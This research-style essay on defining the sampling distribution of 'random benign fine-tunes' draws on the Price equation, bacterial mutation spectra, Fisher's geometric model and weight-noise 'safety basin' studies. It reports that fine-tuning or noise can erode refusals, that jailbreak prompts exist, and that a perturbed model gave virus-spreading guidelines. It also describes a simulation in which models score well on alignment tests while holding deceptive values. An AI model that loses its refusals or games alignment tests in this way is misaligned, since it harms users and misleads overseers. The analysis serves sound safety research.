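# Defining the sampling distribution of random benign fine-tunes

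## Fine-tuning, alignment effects and why a distribution is needed

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained AI model. Developers fine-tune general models to answer medical questions, write in a company's tone or translate Dutch legal texts. The resulting model, also called a fine-tune, often differs from the original in ways that nobody asked for. Some of these differences affect safety. For example, a model may refuse fewer requests for help with a burglary than it did before, or more. To find out which happens more often when the training was not meant to make the model harmful, researchers need a population of fine-tunes and a rule for how often each one occurs. Statisticians call this rule a sampling distribution. Researchers could define one by drawing the training data at random, varying the training settings, adding random numbers to the model without any training,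 or collecting modified models that people have already made.

### Weights, fine-tunes and safety scores

A language model is a mathematical function that turns a text into probabilities for the next piece of text. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers inside that function. There are often billions of them, most of them arranged in rectangular tables (matrices). Training starts from arbitrary values and repeatedly adjusts them so that the function gives higher probability to the text in the training data. Fine-tuning continues from the trained values with new data, usually much less of it. In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) writes the weights of an adapted model as θ + Δθ, where θ is the starting model's weights and Δθ is the update.

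Full fine-tuning can change every weight. A low-rank adapter, usually LoRA, freezes the original weights and restricts the update to each d × k matrix to a product BA, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and the rank r is small. With d and k both 4,096 and a rank of 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers per matrix instead of 16.8 million. An adapter cannot produce most of the updates that full fine-tuning can, so the two methods draw from different sets of possible changes.

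Refusal training is a kind of fine-tuning that the developer does before release. The developer pairs harmful requests with refusals, or rewards refusals over compliance, until the model is likely to refuse. The tendency to refuse therefore depends on the same weights that a user later changes, and ordinary fine-tuning includes no step to protect it.

A safety benchmark is a fixed list of prompts and a rule for judging a model's responses; the judge is often another model. The result is most often a harmfulness rate, the percentage of prompts for which the judge rates the response as harmful. For example, 12 harmful responses to 400 prompts give a rate of 3%.

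### The alignment effect and the harmful share

Let A be a score for alignment, meaning how far a model behaves as its developers and users intend, with higher values better. From a harmfulness rate H one can take A = 100 − H. The alignment effect of a change F to the starting model θ is the score after the change minus the score before:

ΔA(F) = A(F(θ)) − A(θ)

If fine-tuning raises the harmfulness rate from 3% to 7%, the alignment effect is −4 percentage points. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), which studies models that misbehave broadly after narrow training, uses a similar difference. It measures the change from the starting model in how probable a misaligned response is compared with an aligned one. The sign is reversed, so a positive value means worse alignment.

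The harmful share is the probability that the alignment effect is negative:

Pr(ΔA < 0), for F drawn from μ

The symbol μ stands for the ensemble, which is the set of possible changes together with the probability of each. The expression is undefined without μ. If some change F₁ lowers a given model's score and another, F₂, does not, an ensemble that picks F₁ with probability p and F₂ with probability 1 − p has a harmful share of exactly p, so whoever chooses the ensemble can set that share anywhere from 0 to 1. Calling all fine-tunes equally likely does not help much, because one can count them by dataset, by training run or by published model, and each count gives a different μ. A claim such as "seventy per cent of random fine-tunes reduce safety" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies μ.

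On a list of 400 prompts, many small changes will produce ties, meaning that the number of harmful responses stays the same. If 30% of changes are harmful, for example, 10% might improve the model and 60% might do nothing. Harm would then be three times as common as improvement, even though most changes are harmless. Comparing harm with improvement therefore also requires Pr(ΔA > 0).

### Models as mutants

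Much of the interest in the direction of random changes comes from writers who treat AI models as an evolving population. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argued that natural selection will act on AI systems because they meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and variants propagate at different rates. He then argued that competition will favour selfish systems. That claim is about selection; the variation condition requires only that individuals differ, so it doesn't specify whether a new variant tends to behave better or worse than its parent.

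Later papers are more specific about what the variants are. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, linked models on the public repository Hugging Face to the models they derive from, whether by fine-tuning, adapters, merging or quantization (storing the weights at lower precision). They describe the differences between a parent model and its child as mutations. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, says the repository holds more than three million models, most of them derived from a few originals. He treats a model that learns from its parent's output as a random sample of the parent plus a bias whose sign can be measured. Dalla Riva treats fine-tuning as reproduction and changes to the data or the training method as mutations.

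If mutation has a direction, it moves the population that way even without selection, so all of these accounts depend on that direction. Some of them assume it. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) represents a model as a set of beliefs. A mutation swaps one belief for another from a common pool, which Eicher likens to fine-tuning. In the versions with mutation, the pool has three clusters, whose average true values are 0.7 (benign), 0.1 (neutral) and −0.7 (deceptive). If the clusters are equal in size, an incoming belief has an average true value of about +0.03. If half the pool is deceptive and the rest is split evenly, the average falls to −0.15. The sign therefore depends on the mixture the modeller chooses. That is legitimate in a simulation, where the mixture is a setting to vary, but it is no evidence about real fine-tunes.

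Other authors choose differently. Some of the self-copying programs in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) use their own weights as their genome, and the mutations don't depend on what the weights do. By contrast, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) analyses agents that generate several variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. Ordinary fine-tuning fits neither description well, because the person doing it has an aim, but that aim is seldom safety.

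### The Price equation

The place of μ in an evolutionary account becomes exact in an equation that George Price, a chemist turned evolutionary theorist, derived around 1970. It splits the change in a population's average into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives the common form:

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

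For AI models, let i label a parent model and z its alignment score. The fitness w is the number of descendants the parent leaves, and w̄ is the average fitness. Δz̄ is the descendants' average score minus the parents' average score. For each parent, Δzᵢ is the average score of its descendants minus its own score. The covariance and the expectation E are taken over the parents, with each parent weighted by its share qᵢ of the parent population.

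The derivation takes two steps. Descendants of parent i make up a fraction qᵢ′ = qᵢwᵢ/w̄ of the new population. The change in the average is therefore

Δz̄ = Σqᵢ′(zᵢ + Δzᵢ) − Σqᵢzᵢ = Σ(qᵢ′ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σqᵢ′Δzᵢ

and multiplying by w̄ turns the two sums into the covariance and the expectation above. A merge has more than one parent; Frank's definitions cover that case by crediting each parent with a fraction of the descendant.

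Cov(w, z) is the selection term, which is positive when better-aligned models leave more descendants. E(wΔz) is the transmission term, which measures how descendants differ from their parents, weighted by each parent's number of descendants.

Suppose two parent models score 90 and 80, and the first has one descendant while the second has three. Average fitness is 2, and the selection term is −5 because the lower-scoring model has more descendants. If the first parent's descendant scores 2 points below it and the second parent's descendants score on average 4 points below their parent, the transmission term is (1 × −2 + 3 × −4)/2 = −7. The two terms sum to −12. Dividing by the average fitness of 2 gives −6, so the average score falls from 85 to 79. With the same parents and numbers of descendants, changes of +2 and +4 would instead have raised the average by 1 point.

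The sign changes because the ensemble changes. Gardner (2020) explains in *Price's equation made clear* that when a parent has several offspring, the offspring value is their average. The expected Δzᵢ is therefore the mean alignment effect under μᵢ, the ensemble of changes that people make to model i. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, writes this with a matrix Q, whose entries are the probabilities that a parent of one type produces a descendant of another. Each parent's column of Q is its ensemble. Changing Q while keeping the parents and their fitness fixed changes only the second term.

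Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, divides the second term once more, into the plain average change and the covariance between fitness and change. With fitness left unscaled,

E(wΔz) = w̄E(Δz) + Cov(w, Δz)

In the first version of the example, the two parts are −6 and −1. The −1 arises because the model with more descendants also has descendants that deteriorate more. This second part can make a population decline even if the average change per parent is zero.

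Critics have called the equation a tautology. Gardner reports that van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer saying his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. He agrees that the equation is an identity and predicts nothing, but defends it as a general definition of selection. The critics' point matters for random fine-tunes because the algebra holds for every μ, so it cannot determine whether the transmission term is positive or negative. Finding the sign requires specifying the ensemble and measuring the term.

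### Share, mean and tail

The Price equation contains only the mean effect, not the harmful share, but the two are easy to confuse. Harris writes that biological mutation should lower mean fitness "because most mutations reduce fitness rather than increase it". This follows only if the gains are not large enough to outweigh the losses. That may well be true of organisms, but it would need separate evidence for fine-tunes. The following invented ensembles each consist of 100 equally likely changes.

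| Changes in the ensemble | Harmful share | Mean effect | Share losing more than 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 lower the score by 1, 20 raise it by 10 | 80% | +1.2 | 0% |
| 10 lower it by 30, 90 raise it by 1 | 10% | −2.1 | 10% |
| 1 lowers it by 60, 29 lower it by 1, 70 raise it by 2 | 30% | +0.51 | 1% |

A harmful share above one half means that the median effect is below zero, but it doesn't measure how large the effects are. In the top row, most changes do harm but the mean effect is positive. In the middle row, most changes help but the mean effect is negative. The bottom row has a reassuring harmful share and mean, but one change in a hundred wrecks the model, so 300 independent draws have about a 95% chance of including at least one such wreck. The mean is the right measure for forecasting a population's average, but anyone worried about the worst model in circulation needs the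 tail, that is, how often large losses occur and how large they get.

Harris gives a theoretical reason to care about the tail. In his model, people allocate computing resources to AI systems by a fitness criterion that correlates imperfectly with the systems' usefulness to humans. If usefulness has a lower bound, it converges to the value that maximal fitness predicts, but without one, catastrophic outcomes remain possible even when fitness reaches its maximum. Benchmark scores are bounded because a harmfulness rate can't exceed 100%, but two models that both score 100% may differ greatly in the damage they could do.

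### What an ensemble has to specify

A reported share, mean or tail depends on six choices. The first five define μ and the sixth defines A.

- The starting model. If it gives no harmful response on the benchmark to begin with, no change can improve its score, and every change that shows up at all shows up as harm. A model without refusal training has little to lose.
- The type of change, such as noise in the weights, full fine-tuning, a low-rank adapter or a merge.
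- The size of the change, for instance the length of the update Δθ or the number of training steps. Very small changes leave a benchmark score where it was. Very large ones can reduce the output to gibberish, which a judge looking for harmful content may pass as safe.
- The filter that decides which changes count as benign. It can apply to the content of the training data, to the intent of the person who trains, or to the outcome. A filter on outcome that throws out every model whose score fell makes the harmful share zero by construction.
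- The probability weights. Each dataset may count once, or each published model, or each model in proportion to its use.
- The measure, meaning the benchmark, the judge and the rule that turns responses into a score.

Even a well-made measure can get the sign of a change wrong. Eicher gives every belief a test score and a true value, and in his simplest case the two follow a joint normal distribution with means of zero and correlation ρ. The fraction of beliefs that score well on the test but are harmful is then 1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π), which is one in six at a correlation of 0.5 and about one in ten at 0.8. If measured and true alignment effects were related in the same way, with a correlation of 0.8, about a tenth of all changes would be counted as improvements while making the model worse.

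## How biology defines random mutation

Evolutionary biologists have studied the effects of random changes for about a century. They call a mutation random if the organism's need for it does not make it more likely to occur. Random mutations need not all be equally likely, so calling them random does not specify their probability distribution. That distribution matters because the share of mutations that are harmful can depend a good deal on which kinds occur most often.

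### Undirected but not uniform

The best-known evidence that mutation is undirected comes from a 1943 experiment by Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück, which *Isolating Escherichia coli strains for recombinant protein production* describes. They exposed cultures of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* to a virus that kills cells lacking a rare mutation affecting the envelope. If contact with the virus produced the resistance, separate cultures should have contained similar numbers of resistant cells. The numbers instead varied widely, as expected if resistance arises by accident while a culture is still growing, because earlier mutations leave more resistant descendants.

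Textbooks define random mutation in two ways, according to *Evolutionary honing in and mutational replacement* (2023). Some call a mutation random when its cause is a physical accident, such as chemical damage to DNA. Others call it random when it is not Lamarckian, meaning that the organism does not respond to a pressure in its environment by producing a heritable change that relieves it. The paper defends the minority view that interactions within the genome influence which mutations arise. Neither textbook definition refers to equal probabilities, but biologists often treat "without regard to benefit" as if it meant "evenly spread over the genome", as *Bacterial mutation dynamics emerging insights into virulence evolution and drug resistance* (2026) points out. Darwin was more careful, writing that the word "chance", applied to variation, "serves to acknowledge plainly our ignorance of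 the cause" (quoted in *What is mutation?*, 2019).

In recent data, mutation rates vary across the genome but are not lower in more important genes. Radrizzani and Hurst (2026), in *The importance of genes does not predict their mutation rate*, analyzed more than 3,500 spontaneous mutations in *E. coli* and similar data from yeast. They found no lower rate in essential genes or in genes for abundant proteins, contrary to some biologists' proposal that natural selection has lowered the mutation rate in genes where mutations would do the most harm. However, a DNA base's chance of mutating varies about tenfold depending on the bases on either side of it.

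The mutation spectrum is the relative frequency of each kind of mutation. Biologists commonly divide base substitutions into transitions, which swap A with G or C with T, and transversions, which are all the others. Each base has one possible transition and two possible transversions, so if all substitutions were equally likely, a third would be transitions. In *E. coli*, about 54% are. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026) reports that classical population genetics often assumed mutation was equally likely in all directions, and that accumulating evidence has overturned this assumption.

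The mathematics allows any spectrum. In *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution*, Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues (2019) give each genotype its own set of mutation probabilities, much as Harris's matrix does for AI systems, and require only that each set sums to 1. The environment may alter these probabilities; radiation, for example, raises mutation rates. Mutation is still undirected unless the environment makes a change more likely because that change would be useful there.

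### How biologists sample new mutations

The distribution of fitness effects describes how often new mutations help, harm or leave unchanged an organism's reproductive success, and by how much. For bacteria, researchers often take growth rate as the measure of fitness. The effect of a mutation is then

s = (mutant's growth rate ÷ ancestor's growth rate) − 1

so a mutant with s = −0.05 grows 5% more slowly than its ancestor. In this setting s has the place that the alignment effect has for models. The practical difficulty is that organisms with harmful mutations leave fewer descendants, and some vanish before anyone can count them.

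Mutation-accumulation experiments reduce this loss. Researchers start many separate lines from one ancestor and repeatedly restart each line from a single individual, chosen without regard to its condition, so that most harmful mutations persist about as easily as beneficial ones. Sane, Parveen and Agashe (2025), in *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations*, used *E. coli* and moved one colony per line to a fresh plate every 24 hours, always choosing the colony nearest a spot marked in advance. Some selection remains, because a colony goes through about 27 generations in a day and faster-growing mutants take up more of it. The researchers corrected for this by giving beneficial mutations less weight and harmful ones more. Reweighting cannot recover mutations that kill the cell, because a dead cell founds no colony, so the resulting distribution includes only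 survivable mutations.

The method is also slow. In unmodified *E. coli*, 38 lines kept for 300 days and 60 lines kept for 85 days yielded 426 mutations. Strains that lack certain DNA repair genes mutate more than a hundred times as fast, so a single day was enough for them. Researchers have often used such strains in place of normal bacteria. Radrizzani and Hurst advise against this for questions about mutation rates, because in strains without mismatch repair (which corrects copying errors) the most common substitutions run in the opposite direction from the normal ones, and the relation between a gene's activity and its mutation rate can change sign.

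Induced mutagenesis produces mutations even faster, by treating organisms with a chemical or radiation, or by inserting mobile pieces of DNA. The mutagen then determines the mutation spectrum. Ethyl methanesulfonate, a common laboratory chemical, produces mostly one kind of transition, and in yeast its mutations have had a different distribution of fitness effects from spontaneous ones. In deep mutational scanning, researchers build up to hundreds of thousands of variants of a gene and measure them in parallel. Because they know which variants they put in, they can also record the lethal ones. But the library's designers set the variant frequencies, and the results usually concern one gene.

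When biologists can't breed an animal in large numbers in a laboratory, they infer the distribution of mutations' fitness effects from DNA sequences. Harmful variants stay rare in a population, so biologists compare how common variants are at sites where a mutation alters a protein and at sites where it doesn't. *The distribution of fitness effects of nonsynonymous mutations varies phylogenetically across animals* (Lin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to eleven animal species and subspecies. It estimates that between 22% (vaquitas, a small porpoise) and 47% (arctic wolves) of protein-altering mutations in mammals reduce fitness by at least 1%. The highest estimate for insects and birds was 5.4%.

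Lin and colleagues assume that every mutation is neutral or harmful, and estimate only the size of the harm. They also assume that the harm follows a gamma distribution. When they used a lognormal distribution instead, they still mostly estimated mutations to be more harmful in mammals, but the median effect became smaller in vaquitas than in mosquitoes. Their attempt to estimate the share of lethal mutations gave unrealistic values. Lethal mutations are thus hard to estimate from either sequence data or mutation accumulation, and a figure from either method for how often mutations do harm needs a note on how researchers obtained it.

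### Fisher's geometric model

In 1930 Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of population genetics, gave a geometric reason to expect random changes to do more harm than good. His model represents an organism as a point in a space with n axes, one for each trait. One point is the optimum, and fitness falls with distance from it. The organism starts at distance d from the optimum. A mutation moves it a distance r, with every direction equally likely, and is beneficial if the new point is closer to the optimum.

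Let θ be the angle between the mutation and the line to the optimum. The squared distance after the mutation is

d² − 2dr cos θ + r²

which is less than d² exactly when cos θ > r/2d. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given line, and cos θ follows approximately a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. The share of beneficial mutations is therefore about

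1 − Φ(r√n / 2d)

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. Some values:

| Traits n | Distance d | Mutation size r | r√n / 2d | Beneficial share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 46% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 16% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 31% |
| 400 | 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 2.3% |

With n and d fixed, the share of mutations that are beneficial falls from almost half to almost zero as mutations get larger. At r = 0.2, doubling the distance to the optimum nearly doubles this share, because a badly adapted organism has more room to improve. Quadrupling the number of traits instead cuts the share from 16% to 2.3%.

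As Nichol and colleagues note, Fisher worked out the probability that a mutation of a given size is beneficial but left open how often each size occurs. The overall share of beneficial mutations depends heavily on those frequencies. With n = 100 and d = 1, if half the mutations have size 0.02 and half have size 0.6, 23% are beneficial. If nine in ten are the smaller size, 41% are beneficial. Depending on the sizes chosen, the share can be anywhere from just above zero to just below a half.

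If mutations are equally likely in every direction, harmful ones are always in the majority, so the probability that a mutation helps can't exceed a half. Reversing a helpful mutation always gives a harmful one, because the organism then moves away from the optimum, but reversing a harmful mutation can also do harm if the step is too long or mostly sideways. The argument depends entirely on the assumption of equal probability, which real mutation spectra violate. An ensemble that favours steps towards the optimum can have a majority of beneficial changes, even if nobody intended that bias.

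If fitness is minus half the squared distance to the optimum, as in *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* (2026), the mean effect of a mutation is −r²/2 and the standard deviation is rd/√n. An organism farther from its optimum (larger d) therefore has a larger share of beneficial mutations, but the average mutation harms it just as much. For r = 0.2, d = 1 and n = 100, the mean is −0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.02, so a beneficial mutation lies at least one standard deviation above the mean, which gives the 16% in the table.

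Some evidence supports the role of distance from the optimum. *Influenza Virus Drug Resistance* (2014) compared influenza virus grown with and without the drug oseltamivir, reasoning that a drug moves the optimum away from where the virus is. The average beneficial mutation had a selective advantage of 0.026 with the drug and 0.016 without it, and the largest advantage was 0.288 with the drug and 0.117 without it. Lin and colleagues also consider their results consistent with Fisher's model, because mutations did more harm in species with larger bodies and genomes, which they take as rough signs of complexity.

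Other parts of the model are less secure. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* (2026) lists the assumptions that there is a single best combination of traits and that a mutation has the same effect on the traits whatever other mutations the organism carries. Neither assumption holds in general. The large experiments that Li and colleagues review show that the effect of one mutation often depends on others, and that the shape of the distribution changes with the environment.

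Fisher concluded that adaptation proceeds by very small steps, because small mutations are more likely than large ones to be beneficial. Motoo Kimura later pointed out that small mutations also bring smaller advantages and so are more likely to disappear by chance, which makes mutations of intermediate size the most likely to drive adaptation. Kimura's correction concerns which mutations spread after they arise, so it does not change Fisher's figures for how often new mutations are beneficial. Those figures are the ones that have a counterpart for random noise in a model's weights.

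### Changing the spectrum in *E. coli*

If the directions of mutations matter as much as the geometry suggests, changing the mutation spectrum should change the share of mutations that are beneficial, even in the same organism and environment. Researchers can test this in bacteria by deleting a single DNA repair gene, which immediately shifts the spectrum.

In *Shifts in mutation spectra enhance access to beneficial mutations*, Sane, Diwan and colleagues (2023) deleted the *mutY* gene from *E. coli*. Without this gene, most new mutations are transversions. From mutation-accumulation lines, they collected 80 normal bacteria and 79 *mutY*-deficient ones, each with exactly one new mutation, and measured their growth in 16 environments that differed mainly in the food supplied. On average across the environments, 28% of the mutations in the normal bacteria and 36% of those in the *mutY*-deficient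 bacteria were beneficial, meaning that they raised the growth rate by more than 5%.

The deletion might have changed the effects of mutations as well as which ones occur. To check, Sane and colleagues put the same 19 mutations into both strains. The effects were similar in all but one environment, so the difference in the share of beneficial mutations seems to come mostly from which mutations occur.

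The 2025 experiments extended the comparison to seven strains and 694 single mutants. In the table, Δ marks a deleted gene.

| Strain | Transversions among substitutions | Single mutants tested |
|---|---|---|
| Δ*mutS* | 3% | 91 |
| Δ*mutL* | 4% | 97 |
| Δ*mutH* | 4% | 100 |
| Δ*nth-nei* | 11% | 102 |
| Unmodified | 46% | 94 |
| Δ*mutY* | 91% | 113 |
| Δ*mutT* | 98% | 97 |

Sane and colleagues measured growth in a rich broth and in a minimal medium with glucose. The share of mutations that were beneficial was about 2.5 to 12 times as high in the two strains dominated by transversions as in the four dominated by transitions. Across the strains, the median effect ranged from 17.5% slower to 2.5% faster growth in broth, and from 1.3% slower to 6.3% faster growth in glucose. The researchers treated effects within 5% (in broth) or 2.5% (in glucose) as indistinguishable from zero, so neither medium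 shows a clear reversal from a harmful to a beneficial median. Depending on the mutation spectrum, the typical mutation ranged from clearly harmful to roughly neutral in broth, and from roughly neutral to clearly beneficial in glucose.

The proposed explanation is that *E. coli* has long evolved with a bias toward transitions, so most of the helpful ones have already occurred and become part of the genome through natural selection. Many helpful transversions have not yet spread through the population. A strain that produces mainly transversions therefore has more helpful mutations left to find, even though transversions are not inherently better.

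In numbers, suppose a share t of mutations are transversions, and write b₁ and b₂ for the beneficial shares among transversions and transitions. The overall beneficial share is

t·b₁ + (1 − t)·b₂

If 12% of transversions and 2% of transitions are beneficial (invented figures), then 6.6% of mutations are beneficial in the unmodified strain, 2.3% in Δ*mutS* and 11.8% in Δ*mutT*, even though each individual mutation has the same effect in all three strains.

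The 2023 paper tested the idea by simulating populations with sequences of 200 bases as they adapted on 500 randomly generated fitness landscapes, with a fixed spectrum close to that of *E. coli*. At intervals the researchers calculated what share of new mutations would be beneficial if the spectrum suddenly changed. Reducing or reversing the old bias raised this share, and the gain was larger when the new spectrum opposed the old one more strongly or the population had been adapting for longer. The populations took many different routes rather than working through one small stock of helpful mutations, so "used up" is a loose description. When the original spectrum had no bias, introducing one made no difference on average.

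The explanation does not fully account for the *mutY* strain, in which 36% of mutations were beneficial. In the unmodified strain of the 2023 experiments, 29% of transversions and 25% of transitions were beneficial, so by the formula above, even a strain that produced only transversions would reach just 29%. Deleting *mutY* mostly produces one particular transversion, from a G–C pair to a T–A pair, so a finer classification might explain the remaining difference. Chance might also explain it, given samples of about 80.

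In the 2025 data, Δ*mutS*, Δ*mutL* and Δ*mutH* have almost the same proportion of transversions, but a smaller share of mutations were beneficial in glucose for Δ*mutS* than for the other two. The simulations also predicted a gain from reversing a different bias, between mutations that add G–C pairs and those that remove them, but the experiments found none. Sane and colleagues speculate that this bias has flipped more often in the history of bacteria, so neither kind of mutation is depleted.

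These problems affect the explanation of why the spectrum matters, but not the observation that bacteria with nearly the same genome, in the same medium, had very different shares of beneficial mutations depending on which mutations they tended to undergo. The 2023 paper distinguishes an unbiased spectrum, in which every substitution is equally likely, from the spectrum expected from the chemistry of DNA and its repair. It concludes that this chemical baseline varies between organisms and "is not easily defined", which makes it hard to use as a standard.

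### Mutation in a simulation of AI values

Treating fine-tuning as a kind of mutation also requires choosing a mutation spectrum. In Eicher's simulation of evolving AI values, each mutation replaces one of the model's beliefs with one drawn at random from those in the pool that the model does not yet hold. The draw does not depend on the new belief's alignment test score or true value, so the mutation is random in the biological sense. The mix of benign, neutral and deceptive beliefs in the pool corresponds to the mutation spectrum.

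A model's true value is the sum of the values of its beliefs, so a swap under this operator changes it by the new belief's value minus the old one's. On average, that is roughly the pool's average minus the model's own average. With three equal clusters, the pool averages about +0.03, so a model whose beliefs average 0.5 loses about 0.47 per swap, and one whose beliefs average −0.5 gains about 0.53. The simulation therefore builds in average harm for any model better than the pool and average improvement for any model worse than it, much as a given mutation in Fisher's model is more likely to help an organism that is far from its optimum.

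Under strong selection for test scores, adding mutation raised the average final score from 0.70 to 0.96, because random swaps supply beliefs that score well and selection keeps them regardless of their true value. The average true value was slightly negative, and with mutation it fell from −0.058 under weak selection to −0.083 under strong selection. This small decline comes from selecting on test scores, so it is not evidence that the swaps themselves tend to be harmful.

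Eicher extends the comparison with fine-tuning to mixing new data into training and to reinforcement learning from human feedback, because in each case the new model differs only slightly from its parent. The comparison holds for the size of the change but is weaker for how the change comes about. A hospital, for example, fine-tunes a model on clinical questions because the model answers them badly. Making a heritable change to meet a need is close to the textbook definition of Lamarckian evolution. Eicher concedes part of this by calling the reproduction of models "semi-directed".

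A change directed at one trait can still be random with respect to another. The hospital's engineers choose their data for medical accuracy and probably give no thought to burglary requests, so their fine-tune may be random with respect to alignment. It is not random with respect to fitness if fitness means how many descendants a model leaves, as in the Price equation, because useful models get copied.

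That is an assumption about people's purposes, though, and it can fail without any bad intent. A company that is tired of a model refusing harmless questions will pick examples in which the model complies, and the compliance may extend to harmful requests. The ensemble leans towards harm if many users have that aim, but it may lean the other way if many want cautious customer-service assistants.

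The difference also affects what researchers can measure. Bacteria mutate on their own, so a mutation-accumulation experiment can suppress selection and observe the spectrum of mutations that arise without it. A stored model does not change until someone picks the data, the settings and a reason to train, so fine-tunes have no spectrum that exists independently of those choices.

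## Random noise added to the weights

Adding noise to the weights looks like the simplest way to change a model at random, because it needs no training data, training recipe or reason to train. A researcher copies the starting model, adds a random number to every weight and tests the copy. The numbers usually come from N(0, σ²I), which means each weight gets an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. This noise is isotropic, meaning it favours no direction in weight space. Choosing σ fully specifies the distribution of modified models, and a computer can then draw thousands of copies from it.

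### Small noise, large noise and the harmful share

For every draw ε, the opposite draw −ε is equally likely. If the noise is so small that the alignment score A changes in proportion to it, one draw of each such pair raises the score and the other lowers it by the same amount. The harmful share is then one half, whatever the model. Curvature in the score moves the share away from one half, and a second-order expansion shows by how much:

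ΔA ≈ g·ε + ½εᵀHε

Here g is the gradient, which lists how fast A changes with each weight, and H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. The term g·ε has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ|g|, where |g| is the length of the gradient. The curved term ½εᵀHε has mean ½σ² tr H. The trace, tr H, adds up the curvature along every axis. It is negative where the score mostly curves downwards, as it does near a peak, and positive near the bottom of a valley. When many directions contribute to the curvature, the curved term stays close to its mean, so ΔA is roughly normal with mean ½σ² tr H and standard deviation σ|g|. The probability that it falls below zero is therefore

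Pr(ΔA < 0) ≈ Φ(−σ·tr H / 2|g|)

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Some values for an invented model with |g| = 1:

| Noise σ | Harmful share near a peak (tr H = −100) | Harmful share in a valley (tr H = +100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 52% | 48% |
| 0.01 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.02 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.04 | 98% | 2% |

Near a peak, the share of noise draws that are harmful rises from about a half to almost one as the noise grows. The mean effect, ½σ² tr H, does not depend on the gradient and quadruples when σ doubles.

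Fisher's formula follows as a special case when fitness is minus half the squared distance d to the optimum. The gradient then has length d, every curvature is −1 and tr H is −n. A typical mutation has length r = σ√n, so the harmful share is Φ(r√n/2d), or one minus Fisher's beneficial share. Unlike fitness in Fisher's model, a real model's score can also curve upwards, and then most noise improves it.

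The approximation drops third and higher derivatives, so it fails once the noise is large enough to reach regions where the score changes abruptly or flattens out. It also treats the second-order term as a constant, but that term has variance ½σ⁴ tr(H²), which matters when most of the curvature is in a few directions. Finally, it assumes a smooth score, such as the average probability of a refusal, whereas a count of harmful responses changes in steps and produces ties.

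In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly a related approximation loses accuracy as the noise grows. They added noise to OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion weights, and looked at the places in a text where the noise changed the model's most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). A linear approximation predicted the new token in 89.7% of these places at σ = 0.001, 47.2% at 0.004 and 25.3% at 0.006. An alignment score is a different quantity, but it depends on long strings of such tokens, so it is probably no easier to approximate.

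### The safety basin

The first detailed maps of refusal under weight noise used much larger disturbances. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied four open chat models with seven or eight billion weights each, including LLaMA2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B. They drew a random Gaussian direction and rescaled it so that its length in each layer equalled that of the layer's weights. Then they added α times this direction to the weights, moving α in small steps from −0.5 to 0.5. At α = 0.1, the noise in each layer is a tenth as long as the layer's weights.

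At each step, Peng and colleagues gave the model 80 requests from AdvBench, a list of harmful requests, and counted a response as harmful unless it contained a refusal phrase. The harmfulness rate, which this field calls the attack success rate, stayed almost constant for small α in both directions and then jumped almost like a step function. They named the flat region the safety basin. Scores on tests of algebra, history and foreign policy changed much more gradually along the same kind of path. All four models had a basin, but its width varied. It was wider in the 13-billion-weight version of LLaMA2 than in the 7-billion-weight version. The same shape also appeared with a different judge and with different prompts.

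Inside the basin, nearly every copy ties with the original, so the second-order formula has little change to describe. The starting models also had almost no room to improve. On the full list of 520 requests, Peng and colleagues' rates amount to one harmful response from LLaMA2 and 13 from Vicuna, the worst of the four models.

Sample outputs at the edge differed with the sign of α. At α = −0.25, LLaMA2 still solved an arithmetic problem in fluent English, but it also gave guidelines for making and spreading viruses. At α = +0.25, the opposite draw, it refused the request about viruses. At ±0.5 the output was gibberish, which counted as harmful because it contained no refusal phrase. Part of the collapse at the far ends therefore comes from the scoring method.

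On some other prompts, noise made models safer. JailbreakBench, a public collection of prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, contained six that were supposed to work on LLaMA2. Four of them worked on the unmodified model, and some noisy copies resisted them much better. This is probably because the attackers had kept prompts that defeated one exact set of weights, so changing the weights was more likely to spoil an attack than to strengthen it. A Vicuna model without its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, also became safer under slight noise. Noise is more likely to lower a model's safety score on a benchmark it nearly always passes, and to raise it on prompts chosen for the model's failures.

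Peng and colleagues condensed their maps into a score called VISAGE, the average gap between the harmfulness rate and 100% when the noise size α is drawn uniformly from −0.5 to 0.5. Few studies state the distribution of noise sizes explicitly, as this one does. However, the score counts only copies whose harmfulness rate is below 100%, so it excludes the worst results.

### Directions in which the basin is narrow

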